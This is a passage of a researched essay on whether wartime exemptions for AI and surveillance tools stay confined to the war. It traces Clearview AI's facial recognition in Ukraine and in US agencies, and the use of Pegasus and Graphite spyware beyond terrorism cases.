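# Do wartime exemptions for AI stay confined to the war?

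## What is a wartime exemption, and what would it mean for one to stay confined?

A wartime exemption is permission that a government or company grants, because of a war or a named enemy, to supply or use a technology in a way that would otherwise be barred, restricted or refused. The technologies are mostly software: facial recognition, phone spyware, programs that steer drones onto their targets, and platforms that sift intelligence and propose what to strike. In peacetime, privacy law, export control and companies' own terms of use restrict all of these to some degree. Governments and companies loosen these restrictions in wartime, often for reasons that few people dispute at the time.

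Every exemption has a scope, which is the limit of what it permits. Some scopes are narrow, covering one ministry or one enemy, and others are so broad that it is hard to name anything outside them. An exemption spreads when the system, its data, its trained models or its staff are used outside the original scope. How easily it spreads depends a good deal on who granted it and in what form, because the form determines who can widen it later.

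### The forms an exemption takes

A legislature can write the exemption into a law as a carve-out, as the EU did in Article 2(3) of the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. A post on the legal debate site Verfassungsblog explains that the Act does not apply to systems that people market or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Under *Recital 24* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a passage of the Act's preamble, the exclusion applies whether a public or a private body does the work. A carve-out like this is limited only by purpose, with no restriction to a particular war or enemy and no end date. The Verfassungsblog post adds that national security is hard to distinguish in practice from public security, which is ordinary police business.

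Makers of surveillance and AI software often have terms that rule out certain customers or uses. A company can suspend its own terms for one government, or give that government the product for free. The best-known supplier of this kind is Clearview AI. The Star's *Complex questions as face recognition tech joins Ukraine war* (2022) reported that Ukraine was using the company's face-search software by March 2022 to identify dead Russian soldiers. Such a waiver doesn't require a vote, and the same executives can quickly extend or withdraw it.

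A state can license an export to one buyer, or for use against one enemy. Many such exports are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses, and exporters need official permission to send listed ones abroad. In the EU, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, an individual authorisation covers one exporter and one end-user outside the bloc, for up to two years. That time limit applies to the shipping. The buyer's later use of the item depends on other promises, chiefly the end-use undertaking, in which the buyer tells the exporting state who will use the item and for what. Passing the item on to another user or country, known as third-party transfer, usually needs the first supplier's consent. The United States requires that consent in writing, and DSCA, the Pentagon agency that manages arms transfers to allies, applies the rule to any change of end-use and to training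 and technical data as well as weapons. The enemy in a licence need not be a state. Governments received Pegasus, the Israeli phone spyware, for use against terrorists and serious criminals.

Finally, a government can act under an emergency power, which suspends ordinary rules across a whole country for a stated period. Ukraine has been under martial law since 24 February 2022. It must be renewed every 90 days, and the current term runs to 29 January 2027, according to Шульга's *Зеленський продовжив воєнний стан і мобілізацію до 29 січня*, published by Radio Liberty's Ukrainian service. Lawmakers who worry that such powers will outlast their cause can add a sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless they renew it. UK Parliament's *Sunset clause* explains that this lets Parliament decide on the law's merits again. A House of Commons standing order dating back to 1811, described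 in UK Parliament's *Temporary laws*, requires a bill for a temporary law to state its precise duration in a separate clause, so a bill that lasted "until the end of the war" would seem to conflict with it.

### Five limits, and the routes past them

An exemption can limit who may use an AI system, against whom, where, for what purpose and until when. Few exemptions set all five limits. For personal data, the purpose limit has a legal counterpart called purpose limitation, the rule that data collected for one purpose may not be used for another without a new legal basis.

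Use probably spreads beyond this scope most often when the same agency finds a new purpose for a system it already has. Scholars call this function creep. In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) noted that hundreds of publications a year used the term, but nobody had written a paper about the concept. He defines it as a change in what a data-processing system properly does that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. The change is hard to notice because each step looks like a small extension of the last, so there is no single point at which someone has to ask for permission.

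A system can also spread to a new agency, as when an army gives the border guard a login, or to another country that buys it. The Cairo Review's *Governing AI Under Fire in Ukraine* describes how Brave1, the Ukrainian state's programme for defence start-ups, has put several systems into front-line units and is preparing others for export to allies, with the postwar market for battle-tested technology in mind.

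Export officials are worst equipped to see a technology spread when the product stays where it is and the data it gathered, a model trained on that data, or the people who learned to run it move instead. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on teams of humans and robot swarms in disaster work, argues that algorithms, datasets and expertise pass between humanitarian, policing, border and military settings, so asking whether a single device is "dual-use" is too narrow. Its examples, such as flood-mapping software that later supports border surveillance, are possibilities and not documented cases, but the mechanism is clear. An AI model can be passed on as one file, because whoever holds its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it.

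### One licence, worked through

Suppose that country X lets a company export face-matching software to ministry Y, which is at war with Z. The licence allows Y to use the software against Z's forces on territory T until the ceasefire. Y wants to use the software for more than X intended, but its lawyers will make sure it follows the exact wording of the licence.

The user is ministry Y, so Y's own clerks run every search. The police send a photograph, a clerk uploads it, and the police get back a name. American police forces have done much the same under city bans on facial recognition. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021) examined 17 bans and found six cities where, by officials' own account, police could still get results through someone else. Pittsburgh's ordinance does not cover databases and software that another government body runs, and a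 council member who voted for it under protest said at the meeting, "This does not stop facial recognition." San Francisco officials insisted that their ban did cover searches run by others, but the city's police outsourced at least five, according to Washington Post reporting summarised in Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition*. Some people think the gap is a good thing. Charlie Baker, then governor of Massachusetts, argued after the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol that police need the tool for events like that.

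The licence lets Y use the software only against Z's forces, but it doesn't limit whose faces Y may collect. To pick out one of Z's soldiers at a checkpoint, Y has to scan everybody who walks through. After a year, Y has a collection of its own citizens' faces, with the date and place of each scan.

The server and the clerks are on T, but the footage can come from anywhere, such as a railway station in another province, an embassy, or a social media account. If X meant that the people in the footage must also be on T, it needed to write that.

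The licence has no purpose clause. It has only the word "against", which covers targeting a soldier, prosecuting one or refusing a visa to the soldier's brother. Once the software has produced a name, Y has finished using the software, and the licence doesn't cover the name because it has no terms on data. Purpose limitation should then restrict how the name is reused, but legislators have made exceptions to it. UK law now treats several kinds of reuse as compatible with the original purpose, whatever that was, including protecting public security, responding to an emergency and investigating crime, according to *Principle (b): Purpose limitation*, guidance that the ICO, the British data-protection regulator, updated in March 2026. An organisation reusing data for those purposes still needs a lawful basis, and an extra condition if the data is sensitive, but it no longer has to show that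 the new use resembles the old one.

A time limit of "until the ceasefire" is less definite than it sounds. On 5 December 2026 a ceasefire took effect around Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant so that crews could make repairs after strikes had cut the plant off from its external power line. *Localized ceasefire in effect for crucial Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant repairs* (Hyatt, 2026) describes it as local and temporary, and nobody would expect an export licence to lapse over it. But Y's lawyers can then argue that the next ceasefire is also partial, and the one after that. If the front freezes and no one signs anything, the licence never ends. Tying the date to the state's own emergency law would not help much. Ukraine's parliament had approved 20 extensions of martial law before the latest one, according to *泽连斯基提议再延长国家战时状态90天* (李, 2026), a Xinhua dispatch.

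If a real ceasefire comes, Y can switch off "this software" and carry on with its own model, which its engineers trained on pictures they gathered in the meantime.

X could have written tighter terms by setting a calendar date for the permitted use to end, barring Y from passing on results, and requiring Y to delete the gallery. Real paperwork often includes none of these terms. In the June 2025 version of the UK government's *End-user and Stockist undertaking form (EUU)*, the buyer describes the intended use in its own words and promises to stick to it. It also promises not to use the items in connection with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and not to pass them on where it knows or suspects such a use, or to a destination where that would breach sanctions. The form has no date on which the permitted use ends and no line about data or outputs. It has a single yes-or-no question on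 whether the buyer belongs to "the armed forces or internal security forces", so the answer doesn't distinguish an army from a riot squad. The licence itself can carry further conditions, and the UK government's companion *End-user undertaking (EUU) form guidance* counts software, technology, skills and training among the things a form can cover. These are all things that leave the UK, so they don't include the faces Y photographs for itself.

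### When a limit has held

Claiming that a limit held means claiming that someone stated it in words or in code, that someone with the means to exceed it wanted to, and that the limit stopped them. Evidence that someone wanted to exceed it can be a refused request, a lawsuit, an attempted resale or a campaign to change the rule. If a system could not have done the forbidden thing anyway, the rule did not prevent it.

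| Verdict | What happened | With the invented licence |
|---|---|---|
| Held | Someone able to exceed the limit wanted to, and it stopped them | Y asks to keep the software after the ceasefire; X refuses, and the searches end |
| Held until its author changed it | The limit worked until the body that set it widened or dropped it | X keeps the police out for a year, then issues a licence that names them |
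| Use moved elsewhere | The limit bound the user or product it named, and the same use went on through another | Police stay off the system and send their photographs to Y's clerks |
| Failed | Someone exceeded the limit and it did not stop them | Y goes on scanning after the ceasefire |
| Untested | No sign that anyone with the means wanted more | The war ends, Y loses interest and the contract lapses |

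A limit fails if people get past it, whether lawfully or by breaching it. This test is stricter than American arms law, which recognises three sorts of violation (unauthorised purpose, unauthorised transfer and poor security). Y's clerks might commit none of them and still get past a limit. The test applies to each limit separately, not to a country or product as a whole, so an exemption's user limit may hold while its purpose limit fails. A time limit is untested until it expires.

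The second row of the table is separate because the body that wants more than the limit allows is often a ministry of the government that wrote the limit. A rule that the government can rewrite still has some value, since rewriting it takes time and may leave a public trace, but it does not bind the government as it binds everyone else.

A limit counts as "untested" if nobody has shown a wish to cross it. The case for this category comes from a debate about treaties. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states mostly comply with international agreements but denied that this showed enforcement to be unnecessary, because states often write treaties that require little more than they would have done without one. Similarly, a ministry that promises not to use its drone software for fisheries inspection will probably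 keep its word, but we learn nothing from that about whether such promises restrain anyone. A fair objection is that a strong limit may deter people so well that they never show a wish to cross it, and it will then be classed as untested. A comparison can sometimes show that such a limit is working, if the same agency does the forbidden thing wherever the limit does not apply, but often no comparison is available.

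### Two ways to misread the record

A collection of known cases will overstate how often limits fail, because only breaches make news. When an official asks for access and is refused, the request leaves at most a memo.

Official monitoring does not correct this. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that the Pentagon was tracking more than 150 incidents that might have broken the terms of American arms transfers. The State Department, which has to decide which of them to report to Congress, could produce documented decisions for three. Officials learned of 12 of the potential violations from the press or social media, and of 15 from the recipients themselves. Monitoring was also never designed to detect use for an unauthorised purpose, since inspectors mainly check serial numbers and seals. In one case an official noticed markings on American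 vehicles which suggested that the recipient had handed them to an unauthorised unit, but software on a police server has no such markings. The absence of reports of use for an unauthorised purpose is therefore very weak evidence that there was none.

The other mistake is to count uses that predate the war as spread. Police were already using some of the technology later used in the war. The Markup reported that in January 2021, more than a year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Miami police assigned two detectives to run the faces of Capitol rioters through the department's Clearview app. If Miami's detectives use Clearview today, the war doesn't explain it, because they used it before. Spread from Ukraine to Miami would mean that the detectives were searching a database that included wartime images, using a model trained on those images or a feature the company built for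 the front, or acting under a new permission that officials justified by pointing to the war.

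## Where has the facial recognition given to Ukraine gone?

Clearview AI, the New York company whose software Ukraine was using by March 2022, sells a search engine for faces. The company copies photographs from public web pages, including social media, and stores each one with the address of its page. Its software finds the faces in every photograph and turns each face into a template, a long list of numbers. Engineers train such software to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. When an investigator uploads a photograph, the software makes a template from it, compares that with the stored templates and returns the closest matches in order, with links. The templates contain no names, so the investigator gets the name from the linked page, such as a social media profile or the caption of a school photo.

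The investigator also has to judge whether the best match is the right person. Clearview taught Ukrainian officials to look for further evidence, such as a tattoo visible in both pictures, its then chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said in The Record's *At war with facial recognition*. This checking matters more as the collection grows. If the software confused only one pair of strangers in every billion, a search through 40 billion photographs would still bring up about 40 pictures of the wrong people. Clearview's claimed accuracy of 99.85% doesn't establish how often that happens.

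The same facial recognition search can identify a Russian paratrooper or a Kyiv shopkeeper, so only a rule can limit whom officials look for.

### The offer

Days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, Ton-That wrote to Ukrainian officials and offered them free training and access to Clearview's app. *Facial Recognition Goes to War* (Hill, 2022) reports that he suggested using it to identify possible spies and the dead. Clearview's collection already included more than two billion images from Russian social media. Bergengruen, in *Ukraine’s ‘Secret Weapon’ Against Russia Is a Controversial U.S. Tech Company*, quotes Ton-That as arguing that a state has the DNA and fingerprints of its own citizens, "but you don't have a database of your enemies".

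The defence ministry began using the software that March. IT Pro's *Ukraine given access to Clearview AI's controversial facial recognition tech* lists the uses as recognising Russian soldiers, countering misinformation, reuniting displaced families and identifying the dead. ZDNet's *Ukraine reportedly adopts Clearview AI to track Russian invaders* adds vetting people at checkpoints, and notes that the company had not offered the software to Russia. By 24 March officials were also tracing the families of dead soldiers to tell them of the deaths, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, the digital minister, in Reuters' *Ukraine uses facial recognition to identify dead Russian soldiers, minister says* (2022).

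All of these were examples of what the software could do. Reports of the offer mention no forbidden uses and no end date for free access. The only limit was that accounts were for "Ukrainian officials", a large group.

### Eighteen agencies

All the public numbers on Ukraine's use come from Clearview or Ukrainian officials. IAPP's *Ukraine's use of facial recognition to identify dead Russian soldiers could backfire* (2022), summarising a Washington Post report, gives an early count. Later counts from Ton-That appear in The Record and, in 2023, in Ukrinform's *Clearview CEO Hoan Ton-That*. Ukrinform's *Facial recognition tool helps Ukraine identify war criminals* reports the total published by the border guard. Bergengruen's figures, from November 2023, seem to be the latest full count.

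| When | Agencies | Accounts | Searches | Results | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | – | – | more than 8,600 | 582 families contacted | IAPP |
| 2022 | 6 | about 400 | – | – | The Record |
| 2023 | 14 | – | – | – | Ukrinform |
| April 2023 | border guard only | – | – | more than 10,000 people identified | Ukrinform |
| November 2023 | 18 | more than 1,500 | at least 350,000 | more than 230,000 Russian soldiers and officials identified | Bergengruen |

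Searches rose about fortyfold in nineteen months. The last row also gives a rough idea of what they were for. If each identification took one search, about two-thirds of all searches ended with the name of a Russian soldier or official, and the remaining 120,000 include failed searches and searches for any other purpose. The estimate is crude, since officials may have counted people they identified partly by other means, and the total doesn't show how many identifications were wrong. Still, the newer purposes probably made up a small share of the searches in 2023. No comparable count exists for the three years since.

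### From Russian soldiers to Ukrainian suspects

The interior ministry used the matches to build a website, Poter.net (from the Russian for "no losses"), where Russian families could look up the dead. The ministry wanted to counter Moscow's denials of heavy casualties, and by 13 November 2023 the site listed more than 71,000 people. Leonid Tymchenko, a deputy interior minister, told Bergengruen that Russian troops had begun covering their faces even in summer. According to IAPP, some military analysts thought that contacting families directly, sometimes with a picture of the body, might strengthen Russian support for the war.

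At checkpoints, officials looked for infiltrators and also ran the faces of citizens who had lost their papers. From then on, many of the people whose faces officials ran were Ukrainian. Prosecutors used the software on members of pro-Russian militias and on collaborators. The State Bureau of Investigation used it to identify Ukrainian business owners who went on working with Russian companies after the invasion. In April 2023 the border guard discussed with Ton-That how it could use the software in its daily work. It described the 10,000 people it had identified as child abductors, Russian military personnel, "accomplices, traitors, etc.", an open-ended list that could cover many other people.

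All of this has some connection to the war. But Andrii Kulalayev, the head of IT at the State Bureau of Investigation, also told Bergengruen about unrelated cases, such as the identification of drug dealers, and said his agency continued to "explore new possibilities". This is the clearest case of spread in the Ukrainian record. Investigators used software they had received because of an invasion to investigate ordinary crime while the war was still going on.

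The practice seems to have become established. Blavatnik School of Government's *Ukraine* (2026), an entry in an Oxford atlas of AI in criminal justice, records that, as of June 2026, Ukraine's pre-trial investigators use Clearview to identify people. It lists this under general law enforcement, next to software that estimates whether an offender will reoffend, and treats war-crimes work separately. It gives no numbers, so the share of ordinary cases could be large or tiny.

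Koops's account of function creep fits this history well. Each new agency asked for access and got it, without anyone having to reconsider what the software was for. Fedorov has since named customs and banking as possible next uses for Clearview's technology.

### The case for wide access

The best argument for letting many agencies use Clearview is that it has helped find missing children. The Ukrainian prosecutor's office for Crimea used it to search for children whom Russians had taken from orphanages and shelters, and found matches in family pictures on Russian social media. By November 2023 the office had identified 198 of them, confirmed that they were in Russia or in occupied territory, and identified the adoptive parents. It is hard to see how else prosecutors in Kyiv could have done this, since they had no access to Russian records and the adoptive families had no reason to come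 forward.

The same office had tried for years to identify the lower ranks of an armed militia that helped Russia occupy Crimea. With Clearview it quickly identified more than 70 of them, so that police could arrest them when they entered Ukrainian territory. Ukraine has opened over 107,000 criminal proceedings on possible war crimes since February 2022, and prosecutors will be working on them long after any ceasefire. They also use Palantir's software to organise the evidence. If permission to use facial recognition lapsed when the fighting ended, it would stop searches that most people would want to continue.

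That argument depends on the people being sought not appearing in Ukraine's own records, which was Ton-That's point about enemies. It is much weaker for a drug dealer in Ukraine, whom the police can look for in state registers. So one can accept everything the prosecutors say about the children and still object to the drug cases.

Tetiana Avdieieva, a lawyer at Digital Security Lab Ukraine, told Bergengruen that she worried about collaboration with the company "extending into the peacetime systems", and that the authorities could later use such services against activists. She also feared that Russian forces might gain access to the tools when they captured buildings. Juan Espindola, a researcher at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, thinks that officials at war will always find grounds to widen the use of these tools, and that they will still be able to cite the threat after the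 invasion is over. Other critics in Hill's report warned that technology companies could use the crisis to expand with little privacy oversight.

Clearview's collection also includes the faces of people outside Ukraine who have nothing to do with the war and never agreed to be included. Authorities in Austria, France, Greece and Italy consider the collection illegal, which is awkward for Ukraine because it wants to join the EU. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that the company is still contesting a fine from Britain's data-protection regulator and says that an order to delete data could end its business.

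Espindola's forecast has held up so far, since the tool's purposes widened even before the war ended. No public case supports Avdieieva's fear about activists, but that is weak reassurance because officials have been reluctant to explain how they use the tool or how long they keep the data.

### Who could refuse a search

Clearview put some controls on its Ukrainian accounts, which Ton-That described to The Record. The company checks that each account holder is a government official. Users have to enter a case number and a type of crime before each search. Each agency has an administrator who can see the searches and the reasons for them, and can close accounts. Clearview hosts the software, so it can cut off a user or a whole agency at any time.

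Clearview has more control over its tool than most suppliers of wartime technology have over theirs, and it could have used that control to enforce a purpose limit. Its form asks for the type of crime, so it could reject narcotics cases as well as record them, but there is no sign that Clearview ever set it to reject any type. The form also requires a case number, which helps prevent an officer from looking up a neighbour out of curiosity. That requirement doesn't prevent an agency from using the tool on a new class of crime, because drug cases have case numbers too.

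Ton-That also said the company would revoke an agency's access only for "an egregious amount of abuse". At the time of the interview, it had revoked none in Ukraine. Below that threshold, the decision belonged to an administrator employed by the agency whose searches were in question. Clearview's power to cut off an agency is real but untested, since nobody has reported a case in which it disliked a Ukrainian use and ended it.

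The rule that only officials may have accounts may have failed within months. The IT Army of Ukraine, a volunteer hacking force, published a video of a face-search program that resembled Clearview, and appeared to use it to contact the families of dead soldiers. Ton-That said that the company had not given anyone in the group an account directly and that its own information did not match the speculation. Asked whether somebody might have passed on a password, he said only that someone could have shared a screenshot or shown how the software worked. The public evidence doesn't show whether the volunteers used Clearview or another program.

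Nor did the company's refusal to serve Russia face a real test. No report says that Russia asked for access.

### Ukrainian law and the cameras

The company set no purpose limit, and Ukrainian law may not have set a clear one either. Verkhovna Rada's *Парламентське дослідження щодо правового регулювання обліку і використання біометричних даних людини* (2026), a study by the parliament's research service, lists eleven problems with the country's rules on biometric data, which are body measurements that identify a person, such as fingerprints and face images. No single principle limits the purposes for which such data may be used. The law also leaves it unclear which institutions may have access, sets no common rules for storage and deletion, and does not regulate automated face recognition in public places. So investigators may well have broken no clear rule when they moved from identifying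 soldiers to identifying drug dealers.

The study, which is not parliament's official position, proposes a separate law with a closed list of purposes, a ban on reusing data without a separate legal basis, and court control over access in criminal cases. Face recognition in public would need a permit and be limited in time and place. This would be a large improvement, but the list of purposes includes forensic identification as well as border control, missing persons and unidentified bodies, so the police could probably go on searching for drug dealers, now with an explicit legal basis. The study is also mainly about the state's own registers. Clearview's collection belongs to a foreign company, so the law would restrict it only if the chapter on face recognition covered outside services.

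Ukraine's effort to join the EU is behind much of this. The European Commission wants clear legislation on police access to biometric registers, but under the government's accession roadmap, Ukraine is also to prepare, by 2027, to exchange DNA profiles, fingerprints and face images automatically with European police forces.

Parliament has already considered one bill on face recognition in public places, and it would have loosened the rules. In February 2024 seven members of the ruling Servant of the People party registered Bill 11031, on a unified system of video monitoring. Agency for Legislative Initiatives' *Security with Several “Buts”*, an analysis by a Ukrainian think tank, sets out what it contained:

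- The interior ministry would own the system, with cameras in all public places that could record sound and process the data with AI.
- The system would connect to state registers, including those for population, biometric identification, vehicles and taxpayers.
- The ministry could keep data for 15 years or set a different period, and citizens could ask to see their data but not to have it deleted.

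Parliament's digital committee objected that the bill did not describe the purpose of storing, processing and deleting the data. The committee on European integration found that the bill contradicted the aims of Ukraine's agreement with the EU. The think tank added that the sponsors gave national security as one of their main reasons for the system but never clearly explained how it would help against Russia.

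Tymchenko, the deputy minister who had tried out Clearview on photographs of Russian soldiers in the first month of the invasion, presented the bill. According to Biometric Update's *Ukraine prepares law to unify its biometric surveillance systems*, he described it as a way to bring order to existing networks such as Safe City. Those networks are older than the full-scale war. Safe City began with a pilot in Donetsk in 2012, and by 2021 police said its cameras helped in about 30% of criminal investigations. In larger cities it can recognise faces and number plates in real time, and in some it can raise an alert when a particular face appears. The bill's sponsors could still use the war to argue for enlarging the system.

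The war also supplied an argument against joining the cameras to the state registers in a single system, because an intruder would gain access to register data as well as video. Two Chinese companies, Hikvision and Dahua, made 74% of the cameras in the network, and Ukrainian authorities fear that Russia has been hacking them. ZMINA's *Ukrainian security service discovers about 40,000 video cameras Russians could use* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the country's security service found about 40,000 cameras that Russia could use for spying and for adjusting its strikes.

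The bill was probably withdrawn, but the record is unclear. The Blavatnik School of Government entry describes it as still under consideration in June 2026 and, two sentences later, as withdrawn on 3 September 2025. The Verkhovna Rada Committee on Law Enforcement, which had charge of the bill, reports in its *Звіт Комітету Верховної Ради України з питань правоохоронної діяльності за чотирнадцяту сесію* (2026) that 18 bills were removed from consideration between September 2025 and January 2026, and that parliament voted on the committee's business on 3 September. The report doesn't name the 18 bills, so it doesn't prove that this one was among them.

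The bill's failure did not stop the surveillance it would have regulated, and cities kept adding cameras and connecting existing ones. In December 2024, while the bill was before parliament, police in the Chernihiv region opened a surveillance centre with face and vehicle recognition. Human Rights Watch has criticised the lack of safeguards in Ukraine's surveillance programmes and pointed to police officers and system operators who looked at personal data without authorisation. Withdrawing the bill had some value because it kept the interior ministry from getting a single national system backed by statute, but it set no limits on local systems.

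### American agencies

Clearview has also grown in the United States since 2022, and some of that growth resembles what happened in Ukraine. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a contract with the company on 5 September 2025. The federal spending record, USAspending (2025), shows $3.75 million committed, up to $9.225 million with options, and no competing bidder. The record lists the contract's purposes as finding the victims and perpetrators of child sexual exploitation and investigating "assaults against law enforcement officers".

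Few people would object to the work on child exploitation, but the mention of assaults is unusual. 404 Media's *ICE Spends Millions on Clearview AI Facial Recognition* explains that it covers people who clash with ICE officers during the Trump administration's deportation campaign. Officials have repeatedly accused members of the public of assault in these clashes, and prosecutors have later dropped or reduced the charges. A purpose clause that includes assaults on officers can therefore cover protesters whom an officer wrongly accuses.

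In February 2026 US Customs and Border Protection bought 15 one-year licences for Clearview AI's software for $225,000. Biometric Update's *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations* traces the purchase back to two small orders in June 2025, for Border Patrol sectors in Spokane and Yuma. The new contract extended the software to the agency's headquarters intelligence units. The contract's phrase "tactical targeting" is the agency's term for the intelligence and vetting work that supports enforcement decisions, a very broad purpose unrelated to weapons. Clearview must report every month who logged in and how many searches each person ran, but not the reason for any search. A privacy assessment is expected under the contract, but the agency has not made clear whether anyone carried it out.

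The Bureau of Indian Affairs also had Clearview running months before it published a notice seeking six accounts for missing-person cases, according to *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, 2026). *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes a tool that could extend a face search into automated research on the person's background and associates.

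Wider use makes wrong matches more harmful. ID Tech Wire's *Clearview AI* describes a Department of Homeland Security search that returned at least a dozen images, some of them showing a different man and his family. The department's internal databases then linked those images to the person the department was looking for. Ukrainian officials received training meant to prevent this kind of mistake.

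The war may not have caused any of this. Clearview was selling access to American police by 2018, and its customers grew to more than 600 law-enforcement agencies, including ICE and the FBI. None of the American purposes refers to Ukraine, and the deportation campaign is a much more obvious reason for ICE and the border agency to buy more. Clearview's collection did grow during the war, reaching 40 billion images by November 2023, which Ton-That called a 400% increase since the war began, and passing 60 billion by early 2026. Searches by law enforcement doubled in a year to 2 million, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*, from June 2024. But Clearview gets its images by scraping the web, which it was doing before the war and would presumably have kept doing without it.

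The war may have helped Clearview's reputation. The company had been in disgrace since 2020, when the New York Times revealed what it was doing. Ton-That told Bergengruen that the technology "only really is appreciated in times of crisis", and critics accuse the company of using the conflict to improve its image. But no American buyer is on record as citing Ukraine, and ICE was already a customer. Clearview's American growth looks like a parallel development, with little evidence that it spread from the war.

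The photographs that Ukrainian officials upload could change that conclusion. They have run hundreds of thousands of searches, many of them on the faces of dead or captured men, through a service that American agencies also use. It is unclear how long anyone keeps the data from those searches. The American border contract also leaves unsettled whether Clearview, the agency or both keep the queries and results. If Clearview keeps the Ukrainian uploads and trains its software on them, American agencies are already searching with software trained on data from the war.

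## Has spyware licensed for use against terrorists been kept to terrorists?

Clearview made its offer to Ukraine during a war, and most wars end. The makers of phone spyware sell it for use against terrorists and serious criminals, and no government is likely to declare that threat over. The permission therefore has no natural end, and its scope depends on whom the buyer considers a terrorist.

Phone spyware is software that an intelligence or police agency installs on a phone without the owner's knowledge. The US Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026) published a letter in which Gary Peters, its senior Democrat, described a tool that copies messages, photos, files and location data and can switch on the microphone and camera. The spyware can also read messages in encrypted apps such as Signal and WhatsApp, because those apps have to unscramble a message to show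 it to the owner. Some products need the owner to tap a link, but "zero-click" products do not, so even a careful person has no chance to refuse. Unlike a traditional wiretap, which starts on the day police switch it on, spyware also collects whatever the phone has stored over the years.

NSO Group, which makes Pegasus, says it sells only to government intelligence and law-enforcement agencies, and Israel's defence ministry must license its exports. The buyer's own law largely determines what counts as a serious crime.

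Police could once listen to a suspect's calls with a court order and a telephone company's help, but much of what people now send each other is encrypted, and spyware lets police read it. Agencies rarely publicise their successes, so the public record consists mostly of abuses, and nobody outside the agencies can say what share of targets were terrorists.

### Pegasus

In 2021 an international investigation coordinated by Forbidden Stories, a journalists' non-profit, revealed that Pegasus customers had targeted the phones of dozens of European activists, politicians and journalists, according to Rijtano's *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware* (2026). Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026) reports that people close to Jamal Khashoggi, the Washington Post contributor whom Saudi agents murdered in 2018, were also targeted. Someone also used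 Pegasus against nine US State Department employees, according to Schneier's *NSO Group’s Pegasus Spyware Used Against US State Department Officials*. Spying on American diplomats is hard to justify as fighting "serious crime", however the term is defined. By the end of 2021 the US Commerce Department had put NSO on its Entity List, which makes it difficult for American companies to do business with it.

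Spyware can be used for a permitted purpose and still be abused, as happened in Poland. Krzysztof Brejza was running the election campaign against Law and Justice, then the ruling party, when Pegasus infected his phone. The Central Anti-Corruption Bureau had requested the surveillance, and corruption is a serious crime. Brejza told Rijtano that the operators took 85,000 messages covering ten years, found nothing against him, and altered some of the conversations, which national television then broadcast. Polish criminal investigations into the surveillance are moving slowly. In Spain and Hungary, the authorities cite national security and refuse to give victims even basic information.

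Israel's own police have also used a version of Pegasus. In 2022 the newspaper Calcalist alleged that they had hacked citizens' phones without court orders. A justice ministry inquiry led by Amit Merari, a deputy attorney general, found no evidence of that in the cases it examined, but found that the software had given police kinds of data that the law did not let them collect. The court orders seem to have governed whose phones the police entered, but the software took more data than the orders covered.

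### WhatsApp's injunction

The longest legal fight over Pegasus is WhatsApp's suit against NSO, which *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts* (Rijo, 2026) recounts. In May 2019 NSO exploited a flaw in WhatsApp's voice calls to install Pegasus on about 1,400 devices, and WhatsApp, which Meta owns, sued that October. In December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton, of the federal court in northern California, found that NSO had broken federal and state computer-misuse laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. A jury awarded $444,719 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages in May 2025. That October Hamilton cut the punitive award to nine times the compensation, about $4 million, and issued a permanent injunction.

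The injunction bars NSO from building or selling anything that interacts with WhatsApp, or creating accounts there, without WhatsApp's written permission, whoever the target is. NSO must also delete the code that depends on WhatsApp and the data it took from the platform. The ban ought to be easier to enforce than NSO's own rule, since nobody has to decide whether a target was a terrorist.

In June 2026 WhatsApp returned to court and accused NSO of breaking the injunction. In a declaration, Andrew Blaich, an investigator at Meta, attributed 23 new accounts and a series of malicious links to NSO. He described technical signatures that Meta had previously linked to NSO's testing but gave few specifics, because WhatsApp feared that spyware makers would learn how it catches them. On 16 October Hamilton refused to hold NSO in contempt. Contempt requires "clear and convincing evidence", and she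 wrote that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" in limiting the detail, as Smalley (2026) reports in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*. Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital-rights group Access Now, said that demanding such disclosures would give the industry "complete impunity". Apple had dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 over a similar fear of exposing security information. But a court can hardly punish a company on the word of its opponent's employee, and plaintiffs will face the same choice between secrecy and proof in any case that depends on detecting hidden software.

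Hamilton did not find that NSO had complied. NSO clearly wants to be free of the injunction. It was appealing against it in May 2026, and it has told the court that American agencies will foreseeably use Pegasus. If Blaich is right, the injunction has already failed. There is not enough public evidence to tell whether he is right, so it may still be holding.

### Graphite in Italy

Paragon Solutions, another company founded in Israel, presented itself as the ethical alternative. 404 Media's *We Sued ICE to Get Its Spyware Contract* describes a document in which Paragon told ICE that it sells only to agencies on a specific list, though ICE blacked out what the list consists of. Paragon said everyone on the list had passed checks on their "commitment to democracy, human rights, and the rule of law". Italy was the kind of customer that would pass such checks.

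In January 2025 WhatsApp revealed that about 90 of its users in various countries had been targeted with Graphite, Paragon's zero-click spyware. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, and Italian prosecutors later confirmed that Italian journalists and activists were among the targets, according to NPR's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026).

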